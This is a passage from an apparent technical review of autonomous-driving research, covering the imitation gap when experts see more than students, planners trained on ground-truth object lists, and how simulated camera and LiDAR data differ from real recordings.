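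This rule is for scoring models, so it does not show that training on such labels improves a detector's memory. But it follows from the same arithmetic as the van example. A developer can keep a hidden object's box if the object was visible within the span of the model's memory, and delete it otherwise. The window has to match the model because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s takes four seconds to pass a 6 m van, and a detector with a two-second memory would lose track of her halfway and have to guess after that.

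Cautious drivers slow down beside parked vans, and a score of 0.3 for a hidden pedestrian could help a car do the same. But the score should reflect how often people step out on real streets, and the simulator's 30% rate was chosen by whoever wrote the scenarios.

### Imitating an expert that sees more

The same averaging happens when a student copies an expert's driving. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction for a given view is the mean of the expert's actions over all the situations that produce that view.

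Take another invented example, in which the car approaches a side lane behind a hedge. The expert reads the simulator's ground truth, drives on at 10 m/s when the lane is empty and stops when a car is coming. A car is coming 20% of the time. The student sees the same hedge in both cases, so it learns to drive at

0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 0 = 8 m/s

whether or not a car is there. That gives an average squared error of 16, compared with 20 for always driving at 10 m/s and 80 for always stopping. The student has learned as well as it could, and it drives at 8 m/s into the path of the oncoming car.

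With an absolute-error (L1) loss, the student instead learns the median speed, 10 m/s, which takes no account of the danger. A network that chooses among speed classes learns to give 20% probability to "stop" and 80% to "10 m/s". The car then drives at 8 m/s if the controller averages the classes, or at 10 m/s if it takes the most likely one.

In both cases, a careful human would slow down and creep forward until they could see into the lane. This behaviour never appears in the training data because the expert doesn't need to look. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that an expert with privileged information never demonstrates the exploration that a less-informed imitator needs.

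Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the averaging result for any expert that sees more than its student. If s is the full state of the world and f(s) is the part the student observes, the student's best imitation is

π_student(o) = E[ π_expert(s) | f(s) = o ]

the expert's policy averaged over all states that look like o. They call the difference between the expert's policy and this average the imitation gap.

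One of their examples shows that the average can be worse than an action the expert never takes. An agent faces four doors. The first has a code lock and gives a reward of 1 once the agent has learned the code by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates the expert picks one of those three doors at random and gets −2/3 on average, when it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

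According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the gap disappears when the expert's action depends on nothing the expert sees beyond what the student observes. If the expert acts differently in two states that look the same to the student, the imitation loss cannot reach zero. Small errors can also add up over a long drive, because each one may take the student into positions the expert never visited.

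Researchers have tried to close the gap by changing either the student's training or the expert's. Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the expert in states where the student can reproduce the expert's action, and learn by trial and error from a reward elsewhere. Mammadov and colleagues learn a representation that keeps only what expert and student can both observe, and train the expert to act on that. They also have to stop the expert's training from altering the representation, because otherwise the private information gets back into it.

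The second approach is difficult with CARLA's usual experts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that adapting expert and student jointly typically requires an expert that supports gradient-based training and a lot of computationally intensive simulation. PDM-Lite is a set of hand-written rules, so it doesn't support gradient-based training. The practical alternative is to remove the hidden objects from its input. Weihs and colleagues found some support for this in a small grid world, where students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own.

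### Removing hidden objects from the expert's view

In the first fix for PDM-Lite, Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the expert's speed formula so that it waits longer, then brakes sharply and stops about 4 m in front of a pedestrian who is by then in view. Models trained on this data hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while the expert's pedestrian collision rate did not change. The researchers think the later braking gives the model a clear signal to learn from, a person directly ahead. With the default expert, the model has to work out from many different scenes where a pedestrian might appear.

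Nguyen and colleagues went further in *LEAD* and gave the expert a test for visibility, which mismatches like this one had made necessary. They call the mismatch visibility asymmetry, meaning that the expert reacts to objects the student's sensors cannot see. An earlier version of the paper describes the test by Nguyen and colleagues, which runs as follows:

1. At each step, CARLA renders the student's camera view twice more, once with the identity of the object at every pixel and once with the distance at every pixel.
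2. The software turns each pixel back into a point in space by running the pinhole formulas in reverse, using the distance from the simulator. The result is a dense cloud of points on every surface in the camera's view.
3. For each vehicle and pedestrian, the software counts the visible pixels that fall inside the object's 3D box. If the object is not visible, the software removes it from PDM-Lite's input.
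4. The student also has a LiDAR that covers all directions, so objects that only the LiDAR can see stay in. Anything outside the LiDAR's 64 × 96 m grid goes. Without this limit, PDM-Lite reacts to objects up to 96 m away.

The pixels in the direction of the pedestrian behind the van all land on the van, a few metres in front of her box, so her count is zero and the expert does not react to her. Once she leans out, part of her shoulder, say 20 by 40 cm at a distance of 25 m, covers about 128 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but only about 10 in TransFuser's wide-angle cameras. The minimum pixel count for labelling an object "visible" should therefore depend on the camera's focal length.

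The same test could filter a detector's labels, since it answers the question a human annotator answers by looking.

The current version of the paper extends the idea beyond occlusion. The test for vehicles and pedestrians also accounts for weather and time of day, and the expert obeys only traffic lights within the camera's view. Speed limits were another hidden input, because the student does not receive them explicitly and its sensors capture the signs only occasionally. The new expert drives no faster than the traffic around it, even where the posted limit is higher.

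Darkness needs a separate check because a person can be in the camera's view and still be invisible. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a model that turned a corner at night and hit a pedestrian who appeared in the headlights only a couple of frames before the collision. The expert would have braked before she appeared in the image. The training data therefore had no examples of a car moving fast with a pedestrian suddenly lit up in front of it, and the researchers think the model had never learned to brake in that situation.

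### Exact speeds and thin margins

Even for objects in plain view, an expert can have access to noise-free speeds and positions that the student can only estimate. Nguyen and colleagues call this uncertainty asymmetry.

Suppose the car is about to turn across oncoming traffic and needs three seconds to clear the lane. An oncoming car is 40 m away. At 12 m/s it arrives in 3.3 seconds, so the expert goes. At 14 m/s it arrives in 2.9 seconds, so the expert waits. A student that can estimate speed only to within 2 m/s cannot distinguish these scenes, so it learns some mixture of going and waiting. Even when the expert goes safely, it leaves a margin of a third of a second, which is far too small for a driver with imperfect sensors.

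Nguyen and colleagues made three changes to PDM-Lite in response. The expert now brakes when a visible hazard is nearby, even if it forecasts no collision. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. At junctions without a protected turn, it enlarges the boxes of oncoming vehicles before checking for a collision, so it takes only gaps that are safe without knowing those vehicles' exact speeds.

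Adding sensors to the student can also close part of the gap. Adding radar to a camera-only version of the group's newer model, TransFuser v6, raised the driving score on long routes from 43 to 52. Adding LiDAR instead also gave 52, and adding both gave 54. Identifying some hidden objects requires an additional camera. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that TransFuser++ could not yield to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, because it has no rear camera and LiDAR cannot distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles.

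### The LEAD experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested their changes to the expert separately, before changing the model. They used the modified expert to collect a new dataset on the same routes and at the same scale as the PDM-Lite data, then trained TransFuser++ on each dataset. The two benchmarks were Longest6 v2, with 36 routes of roughly 2 km, and Bench2Drive, with 220 routes of about 150 m. Student scores are averages over three training runs.

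| | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Route completion, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on PDM-Lite data | 22.5 | 70.7% | 83.6 |
| Student trained on LEAD data | 34.1 | 62.7% | 84.9 |
| PDM-Lite expert | 73 | 100% | 97.0 |
| LEAD expert | 73 | 93% | 96.8 |

The student's score on long routes rose by half while the expert's did not change, so better driving by the expert cannot explain the gain. Neither can a larger dataset or a different network. The gain is also much larger than the spread between runs, which was 4.4 points for the old data and 1.5 for the new. On short routes, the student gained just over one point. Infraction penalties multiply in the driving score, so a model that makes fewer mistakes gains most on long routes, where it has more chances to make them.

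The student also covered less of each route, although the difference is within the noise. CARLA's driving score can reward an agent for stopping early, because it avoids later infractions, but that does not explain most of the improvement here. Collisions with vehicles fell from 1.37 to 0.65 per kilometre, and collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

The experiment does not show how much of this comes from hidden objects, because Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert's handling of occlusion, traffic lights, speed, weather and safety margins together. The largest relative drop was in red-light violations, from 0.58 to 0.05 per kilometre. Hidden pedestrians are unlikely to have caused that drop, and I suspect it came from the rule that the expert obeys only lights in the camera's view. The experiment also measured driving, not detection, so it gives no estimate of how many fewer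 phantom boxes a detector would produce if its labels passed the same filter. The group's gains on real recordings do not help either, because those runs used only LEAD's perception labels, not its driving.

Nguyen and colleagues also worked on what they call intent asymmetry, in which the expert follows a detailed route but the student gets a single target point. Giving the student three points and changing how the network uses them raised its score on Longest6 v2 from 34 to 42. With the full LEAD dataset, more sensors and a larger network, TransFuser v6 reached 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive. It still finished only 87% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 97% for the expert.

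The difference between student and expert is much greater in a town that was absent from training. On the 12 km routes of CARLA's Town 13, the student, TransFuser v6, scored 4 and the expert, PDM-Lite, scored 58.5 on a version of the driving score that corrects for distance driven. Including Town 13 in the training data raised the student's score to 14.7. Most of the gap between them must come from something other than what the expert can see.

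### Blindfolded experts

Limiting what a demonstrator knows can make the demonstrations possible to copy, and it can also help models generalize. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hid part of the task from human demonstrators and found that models trained on their demonstrations did better on tasks they had not trained on.

In one experiment, people steered a robot arm to fit pegs into matching holes. Ordinary demonstrators saw the view from the robot's wrist cameras, while "blindfolded" ones saw the same view with the hole masked out and had to find the fit by trial and error. Both sets of recordings kept the full images, so they differed only in how the people behaved. The researchers used square and star shapes for training and plus and ellipse shapes for testing. They also tried covering the demonstrators' images with random noise instead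 of a mask.

| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Robot on square, star | Robot on plus, ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
| Noise, up to 100 per pixel | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
| Noise, up to 170 | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
| Noise, up to 200 | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Hole masked out | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

A person who sees the hole turns the peg to the right angle and pushes. The robot can copy that movement for a square, but it is useless for an ellipse. Probing for the opening works for any shape. The noise results show that a crude blindfold can work, but too much blindfolding ruins the demonstrations.

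A second experiment with maze games showed the same pattern. Blindfolded players saw only their immediate surroundings and took about 52 steps to reach the goal, compared with 29 for players who saw the whole maze. Models trained on recordings of either group did about equally well on the mazes from training, but only those trained on the blindfolded players kept improving on new ones. The model trained on the ordinary players still failed to generalise when it was given 4,600 recordings instead of 2,000 to match the total number of steps, so longer recordings do not explain the difference.

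Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in new tasks. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of training tasks and I measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on information about the particular task. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as collecting four times as many tasks. Another term accounts for any actions that the blindfold makes worse, and it is small if the blindfolded person still succeeds.

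The theory and the driving work both support giving the expert less information, but for different reasons. Nguyen and colleagues hid from the expert what the student cannot see, so that the student could copy the expert. Zisselman and colleagues wanted the expert to behave more generally, so they hid even things that the robot can see. Their method also needs a model with memory, because an expert who is searching chooses each move based on what has already failed.

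Nobody has shown that the second effect carries over to driving, where trial and error would mean hitting things. A milder form of it appears in LEAD. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues describe the modified expert pulling out into an unsafe gap because it could not see the oncoming vehicle, then maneuvering past. A student is likely to make the same mistake, and this expert's recordings include a recovery from it.

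## Planners that learned from perfect object data

A developer can use a program that drives well on ground truth as the car's planner, instead of using it to teach a student. On the road, a detector gives the planner input in the same format as the simulator did, either a list of boxes or a map drawn from them. But the detector's output contains errors that never occurred in the planner's training.

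### From a detection error to the brakes

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) uses a simple braking rule, which makes the effect of each error easy to follow. The rule considers every object overlapping a 2.4 m wide corridor ahead of the car, computes the deceleration needed to stop 2 m behind the most restrictive one, and then chooses between keeping speed, decelerating and braking hard. For a stationary object at distance d and a car at speed v, the deceleration is v² / (2(d − 2)).

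Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and the detector falsely reports a pedestrian in the corridor 12 m ahead. Under the rule, the car brakes hard, at 100 / 20 = 5 m/s². If the false alarm lasts for one frame at ten frames a second, the car loses 0.5 m/s. If it lasts a full second, the car loses half its speed, and a driver behind who has not yet reacted ends up 2.5 m closer.

If a real pedestrian steps out at the same spot and the detector finds her at once, the rule again requires 5 m/s² and the car stops comfortably. If the detector misses her for half a second, only 7 m remain and the rule requires 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Braking at 8 m/s², the car stops 75 cm short of her. If the miss lasts 0.8 seconds, the car hits her at 6 m/s.

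Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Cong and Luong tried ignoring any detection that had not also appeared in the two previous frames. This removes phantoms that last one frame but delays every real detection by 0.2 seconds, or 2 m of travel in the example. It also discarded 26–32% of all detections on KITTI, an older set of real driving recordings.

Position errors matter most at the edge of the corridor. If the parked van's side is 1.4 m from the car's centre line, it is 20 cm outside the corridor. A box placed 30 cm too far left puts the van inside the corridor, and with its near end 17 m away the rule requires braking at 3.3 m/s². Cong and Luong show a real case from nuScenes in which a detector running on low-resolution images missed a bus that was outside the corridor. At higher resolution it found the bus but placed it inside, and the car braked hard, so missing the bus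 led to the better decision in that frame.

Errors in estimated speed have a subtler effect. Suppose a car using PDM-Lite's speed formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, follows another with a 20 m gap, both at 10 m/s. With a desired speed of 15 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the following car accelerates at 0.1 m/s². If the detector underestimates the leading car's speed by 2 m/s, the following car brakes at 0.7 m/s². If it overestimates the speed by the same amount, the car accelerates at 0.7 m/s². An estimate that jumps between the two makes the car alternately brake and accelerate, even though the vehicle ahead is moving at constant speed.

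Flickering tracks are a problem for planners that use an object's history. The main planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a CARLA benchmark for planners that use ground truth, receive two seconds of each vehicle's past positions, linked by the simulator's permanent ID for that vehicle. A real tracker has to link the positions itself, and a car that drops out for a few frames can return as a new object with no history.

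The effect of an input error on a hand-written rule can be calculated in advance, as above, but this may not be possible for a neural network trained only on exact input.

### DriveAdapter

*DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured how badly a learned planner can fail on predicted input. The planner was Roach, which had learned to drive in CARLA by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Its input is an overhead map with separate layers for roads, lanes, the route, vehicles, pedestrians and stop signals. Each cell in a layer is 0 or 1.

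The researchers froze Roach's weights and trained a strong perception model to predict the map that Roach takes as input, using four cameras and a LiDAR. On the long routes of CARLA's Town 5, Roach scored 74.2 with the true map and 8.9 with the predicted one. With the predicted map, it still completed 93% of the distance, but infraction penalties cut its score by nine tenths. The predicted maps had blurry and incomplete vehicles and lanes, and sometimes showed the wrong traffic light state. Their mean overlap with the true maps (intersection over union) was 0.35. The researchers drew the true route into the predicted maps, so route errors did not contribute to the drop in score.

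Their remedy leaves Roach frozen and inserts a small trainable network, an adapter, before each of its layers. If Hᵢ₋₁ is the output of one layer and Fᵢ₋₁ is a set of features taken directly from the perception model, then

H′ᵢ₋₁ = Adapterᵢ₋₁(Hᵢ₋₁, Fᵢ₋₁), Hᵢ = Teacherᵢ(H′ᵢ₋₁)

where Teacherᵢ is Roach's next layer. The feature-alignment loss compares each adapter's output with H*ᵢ₋₁, the value that the same layer produces when Roach receives the true map:

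Lᵢ = smooth L1(H′ᵢ₋₁, H*ᵢ₋₁)

Smooth L1 is an absolute difference that becomes squared near zero. The adapters therefore learn to correct the signal layer by layer.

Copying Roach's internal features is a mistake when Roach drives badly. Hand-written rules, such as one for emergency braking, raise its score on true maps from 74.2 to 87.0. A mask turns off the alignment loss for training frames where a rule overrode Roach. A second loss, on the final driving action, trains the adapters to reproduce the rule's action instead.

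| Version | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner, predicted map, no adapters | 8.9 | 93.2% | 0.09 |
| Full DriveAdapter | 61.7 | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| Without the feature-alignment loss | 45.4 | 69.1% | 0.66 |
| Without the mask | 56.9 | 85.4% | 0.65 |
| Without the action loss | 47.1 | 90.5% | 0.52 |
| Adapters in the early layers only | 47.2 | 93.9% | 0.47 |
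| Adapters in the late layers only | 54.3 | 79.9% | 0.69 |
| Without the perception model's own features | 34.8 | 82.3% | 0.43 |
| Planner not frozen | 49.0 | 73.2% | 0.72 |

Removing the perception model's own features causes the largest drop in performance. Without them, the adapters have only the predicted map, and if that map misses a pedestrian, they cannot recover the pedestrian's position. Much of the performance lost in the original arrangement therefore came from reducing perception to a map of yes-or-no cells.

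Training the Roach planner further on 189,000 frames also made it worse. Jia and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since Roach had originally learned from millions of steps of trial and error.

The adapters did not clearly beat training a student from scratch. ThinkTwice, a student from the same year trained by imitation, scored 65.0 on the same routes, while DriveAdapter scored 61.7, or 65.9 with an extra trajectory output. All of these results come from CARLA, so a sim-to-real gap did not add to the perception model's errors.

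### Replacing one input at a time

In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) started from the same kind of planner as Roach and replaced individual layers of its input, showing which parts of the map matter. Their scores are on a 0-to-1 scale but are not quite CARLA's usual ones, since one agent's average route completion was above 1.

| Change to the planner's input | Driving score |
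|---|---|
| None (all ground truth) | 0.778 |
| Roads and lane lines predicted from cameras | 0.729 |
| Roads and lane lines removed, planner retrained | 0.868 |
| Stop zones replaced by a true yes/no signal | 0.747 |
| Stop zones replaced by a predicted yes/no signal | 0.659 |
| Route predicted from true roads and target points | 0.484 |
| Route replaced by a blurred spot at the next target point | 0.018 |

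The planner performed almost as well when its road and lane layers came from a perception model, even when those layers were visibly poor. It mostly ignored them and followed the route layer, so this result is not evidence of robustness. A planner trained without any roads or lanes did better. Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, because the original planner's standard deviation over three runs was 0.19. Performance dropped much more when the route was predicted, but that result comes from a single run, and that planner needed twice as much training.

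An accuracy score for the perception model would not have predicted any of this, because the effect of an error depends on how much the planner relies on the input that contains it.

Vehicles and pedestrians remained ground truth in every row. The perception model that tried to predict all the layers together reached an overlap of only 0.40 for vehicles and 0.01 for pedestrians, so Özsüer and colleagues left those two out of the predicted layers. The study therefore did not test how missed pedestrians or falsely detected cars affect the planner.

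Özsüer and colleagues also found that the perception model failed far more severely during the planner's training than on its own validation data. Early in reinforcement learning, a planner drives erratically, which puts the cameras in positions that recordings of sensible driving don't include.

### How much exact input is worth

*Bench2Drive-Plan* reaches a less worrying conclusion. It compares PLUTO, a planning design developed for ground-truth input, with VAD, which was developed for cameras, and swaps their inputs on Bench2Drive's short routes.

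| Planning design | Ground-truth input | Learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| VAD | 48.8 | 44.3 |

Ground-truth input adds three to four points in either design, while the choice of design makes a difference of about 16 points. *Bench2Drive-Plan* concludes that ground-truth input gives no large inherent advantage.

This does not contradict DriveAdapter, because the two experiments tested different conditions. Each version in *Bench2Drive-Plan* appears to have been trained on the kind of input it later received, whereas Roach was first given predicted maps during the test. The learned perception also passes the planner several hundred feature vectors, which can represent uncertainty in ways that a list of boxes cannot.

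The advantage is also probably small in this comparison because PLUTO makes poor use of exact input. It scores 64.7 on Bench2Drive, while PDM-Lite scores 97 with the same simulator state and camera-based systems such as SimLingo reach 85. A planner that uses good information poorly loses little when that information gets worse. How much a planner near PDM-Lite's level would lose is still unknown.

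On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, PLUTO scored 87.9 out of 100 with annotated objects and maps, and the best of four older sensor-based systems scored 84.0. Adding a front camera image to the ground truth helped three of five planners on NAVSIM but did not consistently help in CARLA. Real images may contain useful cues that the object annotations leave out.

Cong and Luong fed real detector outcomes into existing planners, which is closer to how a frozen planner would run on a real car. They ran the same detector at 320 and 640 pixels on front camera images from 1,440 moments in nuPlan, a set of recorded drives. For each resolution, they deleted the recorded objects that the detector had missed and added its unmatched detections as stationary objects. They then ran PDM-Closed, a published rule-based planner, on both resulting object lists. A safety loss penalised collisions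 and passing within a metre of a recorded object.

Switching from the low to the high resolution changed PDM-Closed's safety loss in 45 of the 1,440 moments and worsened it in 20 of those. When Cong and Luong left out the unmatched detections, so that the detector could only miss objects, the loss changed in only 6 moments. Most of the changes therefore came from false alarms. The higher resolution raised the number of false alarms per moment from 0.8 to 1.7 and the number of real objects found from 5.4 to 7.7.

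The 3% figure measures the effect of using a better detector, not the effect of replacing ground truth with a detector, so it doesn't show how often detector errors affect a planner. Both object lists came from a detector, and each lacked more than half of the roughly 18.5 recorded objects in the camera's view. The objects that the detector did find kept their recorded positions and speeds, so the comparison excluded jitter and speed errors. It also treated each decision separately, so one error could not lead to another.

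The effect also depends on the planner. With a second planner, based on the Intelligent Driver Model, the safety loss changed in only 5 moments on the same detections. On a larger set of 34,149 nuScenes frames with the corridor braking rule, the higher resolution changed the loss in 2,893 frames and made it worse in 47% of them. Choosing a detector by mAP alone could therefore result in a car that brakes less sensibly.

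### Why train on object lists at all

Despite these problems, researchers train some planners on object lists alone because it is faster. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator that produces no images or laser points. Up to 150 simulated road users share each world, and one small network controls them all, learning by trial and error. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and a trillion steps in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. An earlier planner that learned from CARLA's rendered images took about 20 days for 20 million steps, according to Jia and colleagues.

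The resulting planner beat specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo's recorded scenarios without training on data from any of the three. In its own simulator, it averaged 3 million km between incidents. A later attempt to reproduce it with public software, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), did not reach that performance.

GIGAFLOW includes some uncertainty. It adds noise to the car's own state, varies how vehicles respond to commands, and hides other drivers' goals and part of the surroundings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this noise modelling minimalistic, and it does not imitate any particular detector. The planner still handled nuPlan and Waymo object data, which labelling software had extracted from real sensor recordings, with some traffic lights missing and some obstacles appearing late. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, nine of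 them unavoidable because of invalid starting positions or sensor noise, such as another road user appearing inside the car.

That is encouraging, but software that labels a recording afterwards can use the whole recording, and a car's detector has only what has happened so far. The planner leaves all of the following to perception:

- the size, position, heading and velocity of every nearby road user
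- obstacles of any kind, which GIGAFLOW represents as vehicles that do not move
- lanes and road edges, from a map or from the sensors
- stop lines and the current state of each traffic light

Perception also has to supply most of the memory. GIGAFLOW's network computes each action from the current input alone. If a pedestrian disappears from the list for a second, the planner has no record of her, so a tracker has to keep her on it.

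Rendering has become faster. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator that produces camera views at 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one GPU. Training a large camera-based model entirely by trial and error still takes too much compute, because running and updating the network is now the slow step. The paper also reports that driving learned this way works from real camera input after light adaptation of the perception part.

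### Choosing a remedy

Adding noise to the object list is the only remedy that keeps the full speed of a simulator like GIGAFLOW, but the noise has to resemble the detector's errors. If a developer deletes each pedestrian from 10% of frames at random, five misses in a row occur only once in 100,000 cases, and the planner learns to expect a missing pedestrian to reappear in the next frame. A real detector may miss a person in dark clothing in every frame until she is close, a situation the planner has almost never trained on.

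Detection errors also depend on distance. In Cong and Luong's nuPlan test, the detector found 29% of objects at low resolution and 42% at high resolution, but within 10 m it found 65% at either resolution. A noise model should therefore make misses depend on distance, occlusion and whether the detector missed the object a moment ago.

An error pattern taken from another dataset can mislead. Cong and Luong fitted a detection profile to 46,469 objects from KITTI and used it in place of real detections on nuPlan. The profile predicted that the higher resolution would raise the share of objects found by 34 percentage points, but the real gain was 12. The safety loss of the planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model changed in 47 moments with the KITTI profile, compared with 5 with real detections.

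Training the planner on a detector's actual output avoids having to model the detector's errors, since the output already contains them in realistic patterns. But every training example then needs sensor data, which gives up most of the speed of training on object data alone. The output should come from recordings that the detector did not train on, because a detector makes fewer mistakes on its training frames than it will on the road. Each new version of the detector may also require retraining the planner.

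Adapters suit a developer who already has a strong planner and does not want to make it worse. They need sensor data matched with ground truth, which is easy to get in simulation but expensive to collect on real roads. Jia and colleagues suggest training the planner in a simulator and fitting the adapters on real data, but they did not test this.

Joint training of perception and planning lets the planning loss influence what the perception model keeps. The top systems in *Bench2Drive-Plan* use learned perception in broadly this way, but they differ from PLUTO in too many respects to credit their lead to joint training alone. Joint training is also sensitive to the balance between losses. In VAD, the planning loss was much smaller than the perception loss, and rescaling it raised the driving score from 47.5 to 51.4. Also discarding perceived objects with a confidence below 0.5 raised the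 score to 56.4.

No experiment has compared these four remedies on one planner and one detector. Fitted noise is the natural first step for a planner trained on object lists, followed by fine-tuning on real detector output if the budget allows. With any of the remedies, the errors should come from running the detector on real recordings, because its mistakes on rendered images may be as poor a guide to its mistakes on the road as the KITTI profile was for nuPlan.

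## How simulated sensor data differs from real recordings

Differences in appearance and in content both contribute to the sim-to-real gap. Rendering a parked van with spotless, evenly lit paint is part of the appearance gap, and leaving out the rubbish bins that stand beside vans on real streets is part of the content gap. Papers draw the line between the two differently. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) defines the appearance gap by comparing images of scenes with the same boxes and classes, so a van of the wrong shape inside a box of the right size counts as appearance, whereas *CARLA2Real* (2024) lists geometry under content.

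### Cameras

Renderers use a limited set of textures and a simplified lighting model. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review evidence that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their fine detail, probably for this reason. A detector trained on such images can learn to identify vehicles by their smooth panels and crisp outlines. It may then miss a real van covered in dirt, lettering and reflections, or give it a low confidence score. Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss this kind of failure as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that is an artefact of the synthetic data.

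CARLA's camera has settings for exposure, motion blur and grain, but these are game-engine effects and do not reproduce a particular camera. Real cameras adjust their exposure with a delay, so the first frames after a tunnel can be almost white. At night they amplify noise along with the weak signal. A pedestrian in dark clothing might be only three brightness levels (out of 256) darker than the wall behind her. In a noise-free rendering, that difference shows her outline exactly. If real noise varies by ten levels from pixel to pixel, a detector that learned to follow faint, clean edges misses her.

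Motion blur removes edges from real images. If the car turns at 30° per second and the camera exposes each frame for 20 ms, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels smears the whole image sideways by about 10 pixels, a third of the width of a pedestrian 20 m away. Compression then discards faint detail in small blocks of pixels. At 80 m the same pedestrian is 7 or 8 pixels wide, about the width of one JPEG block. A detector trained on sharp, uncompressed images may depend on detail that real images lack.

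Having few vehicle models affects distance estimates as well as recognition, because a camera-based detector judges distance partly by apparent size. Suppose every van in the simulator is 2.5 m high. The detector can learn that a van 100 pixels tall is 25 m away. A real van 2 m high, seen by the same camera, is also 100 pixels tall when it is 20 m away, so the detector places it 5 m too far back. This error exceeds the loosest matching threshold in nuScenes, 4 m, so the van counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

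CARLA also simulates event cameras, in which each pixel reports when its brightness changes by more than a threshold, with microsecond timing precision. CARLA imitates this by comparing successive rendered frames. Tan, Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, ran the simulation at 30 frames per second. At that rate, a car moving at 10 m/s jumps 33 cm between frames, whereas a real sensor records a continuous stream of changes. A detector trained on the simulated data can learn to rely on evenly timed bursts with no stray events.

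Tan and colleagues trained the same network seven times on about 38 minutes of traffic recordings from a fixed camera at intersections. They started with only simulated recordings and replaced another seventh of them with real ones for each new run. On a test set of day and night scenes, mAP rose from 4.3 with no real data to 15.7 with 86% real data. These numbers give only a rough idea of the gap, because the researchers trained no model entirely on real data, and the paper describes the test data as fully real in one place and nearly half simulated in another. The score of 15.7 is also low, so the task was probably hard even with mostly real training data.

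### LiDAR

A simulated laser ray usually produces a point whenever it meets a surface. A real pulse produces one only if enough light comes back, and dark, wet or glassy surfaces return little. In *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) recorded autonomous race cars on an oval track in Las Vegas and replayed the same runs in a simulator, using the cars' GPS traces. The target car had an average of 251 points on it in the simulated scans and 219 in the real ones. Few of the real points fell on the tyres, which are dark and curve away from the laser. A detector trained on the simulated runs can learn to rely on wheel points that a real LiDAR barely records.

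When Huch and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the simulated points, results on real data became slightly worse, probably because real sensors lose points mostly on particular surfaces.

How the simulator models glass has a larger effect. *Synth It Like KITTI* trained a LiDAR detector on CARLA data and tested it on cars in KITTI at the benchmark's moderate difficulty. Average precision was 54.0 when simulated car windows blocked the laser and 62.8 when they let it through. When the windows block the laser, the detector learns cars as closed shells, but a real car's point cloud has holes where the windows are.

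LiDAR also reports an intensity for each point, the strength of the reflection. *Synth It Like KITTI* added an intensity model based on surface angle and brightness. Average precision rose from 89.6 to 89.9 in simulation but fell from 64.3 to 55.5 on KITTI's real recordings, because the network had learned a pattern in the simulated values that real intensities do not follow.

A simulated lidar ray has no width, but a real beam might widen by 2 mm per metre. At 20 m it would be 4 cm across and could hit both the edge of a van and the wall behind it. The sensor may then report a point in the empty space between them. A detector that has learned to place boxes by the clean edges in simulated data will misjudge where the van ends.

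Real distance measurements are also noisy. Adding random errors of 2 cm to the simulated distances raised average precision on the real race recordings from 38.2 to 41.6. *Synth It Like KITTI* found that added noise made no difference, and attributes this to its detector grouping points into small cells that absorb the errors. That may not be the whole explanation, because Huch and colleagues report consistent results for a second detector that also groups points.

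The number of lidar points on an object depends on the angle between neighbouring rays, which *Generative Range Imaging for Learning Scene Priors of 3D LiDAR Data* (2022) treats as a separate source of domain shift. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, a mismatch in point density hurt performance only when the training data were denser than the test data. A detector trained only on cars with many points may not recognise a car with few.

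Rain and spray add points where the simulator has empty air. If every cluster above the road was a solid object in training, the detector can report a vehicle in the spray behind a lorry. A wet road also reflects the lidar pulse away from the sensor, so ground points disappear. *Robo3D* (2023) also describes dust and insects on the sensor, which can block some of its beams until somebody cleans it.

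Vehicles that move during a sweep are recorded with the wrong shape as well as the wrong position. An oncoming car passing close by can span a quarter of the circle. At 15 m/s, it moves 38 cm in the 25 ms the sensor takes to scan that quarter, so its point cloud is about 8% too long or too short, depending on which way the sensor turns. A simulator that captures the whole circle in one instant records every car at its exact length, so a detector trained on its data gets no examples of this distortion.

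### Radar

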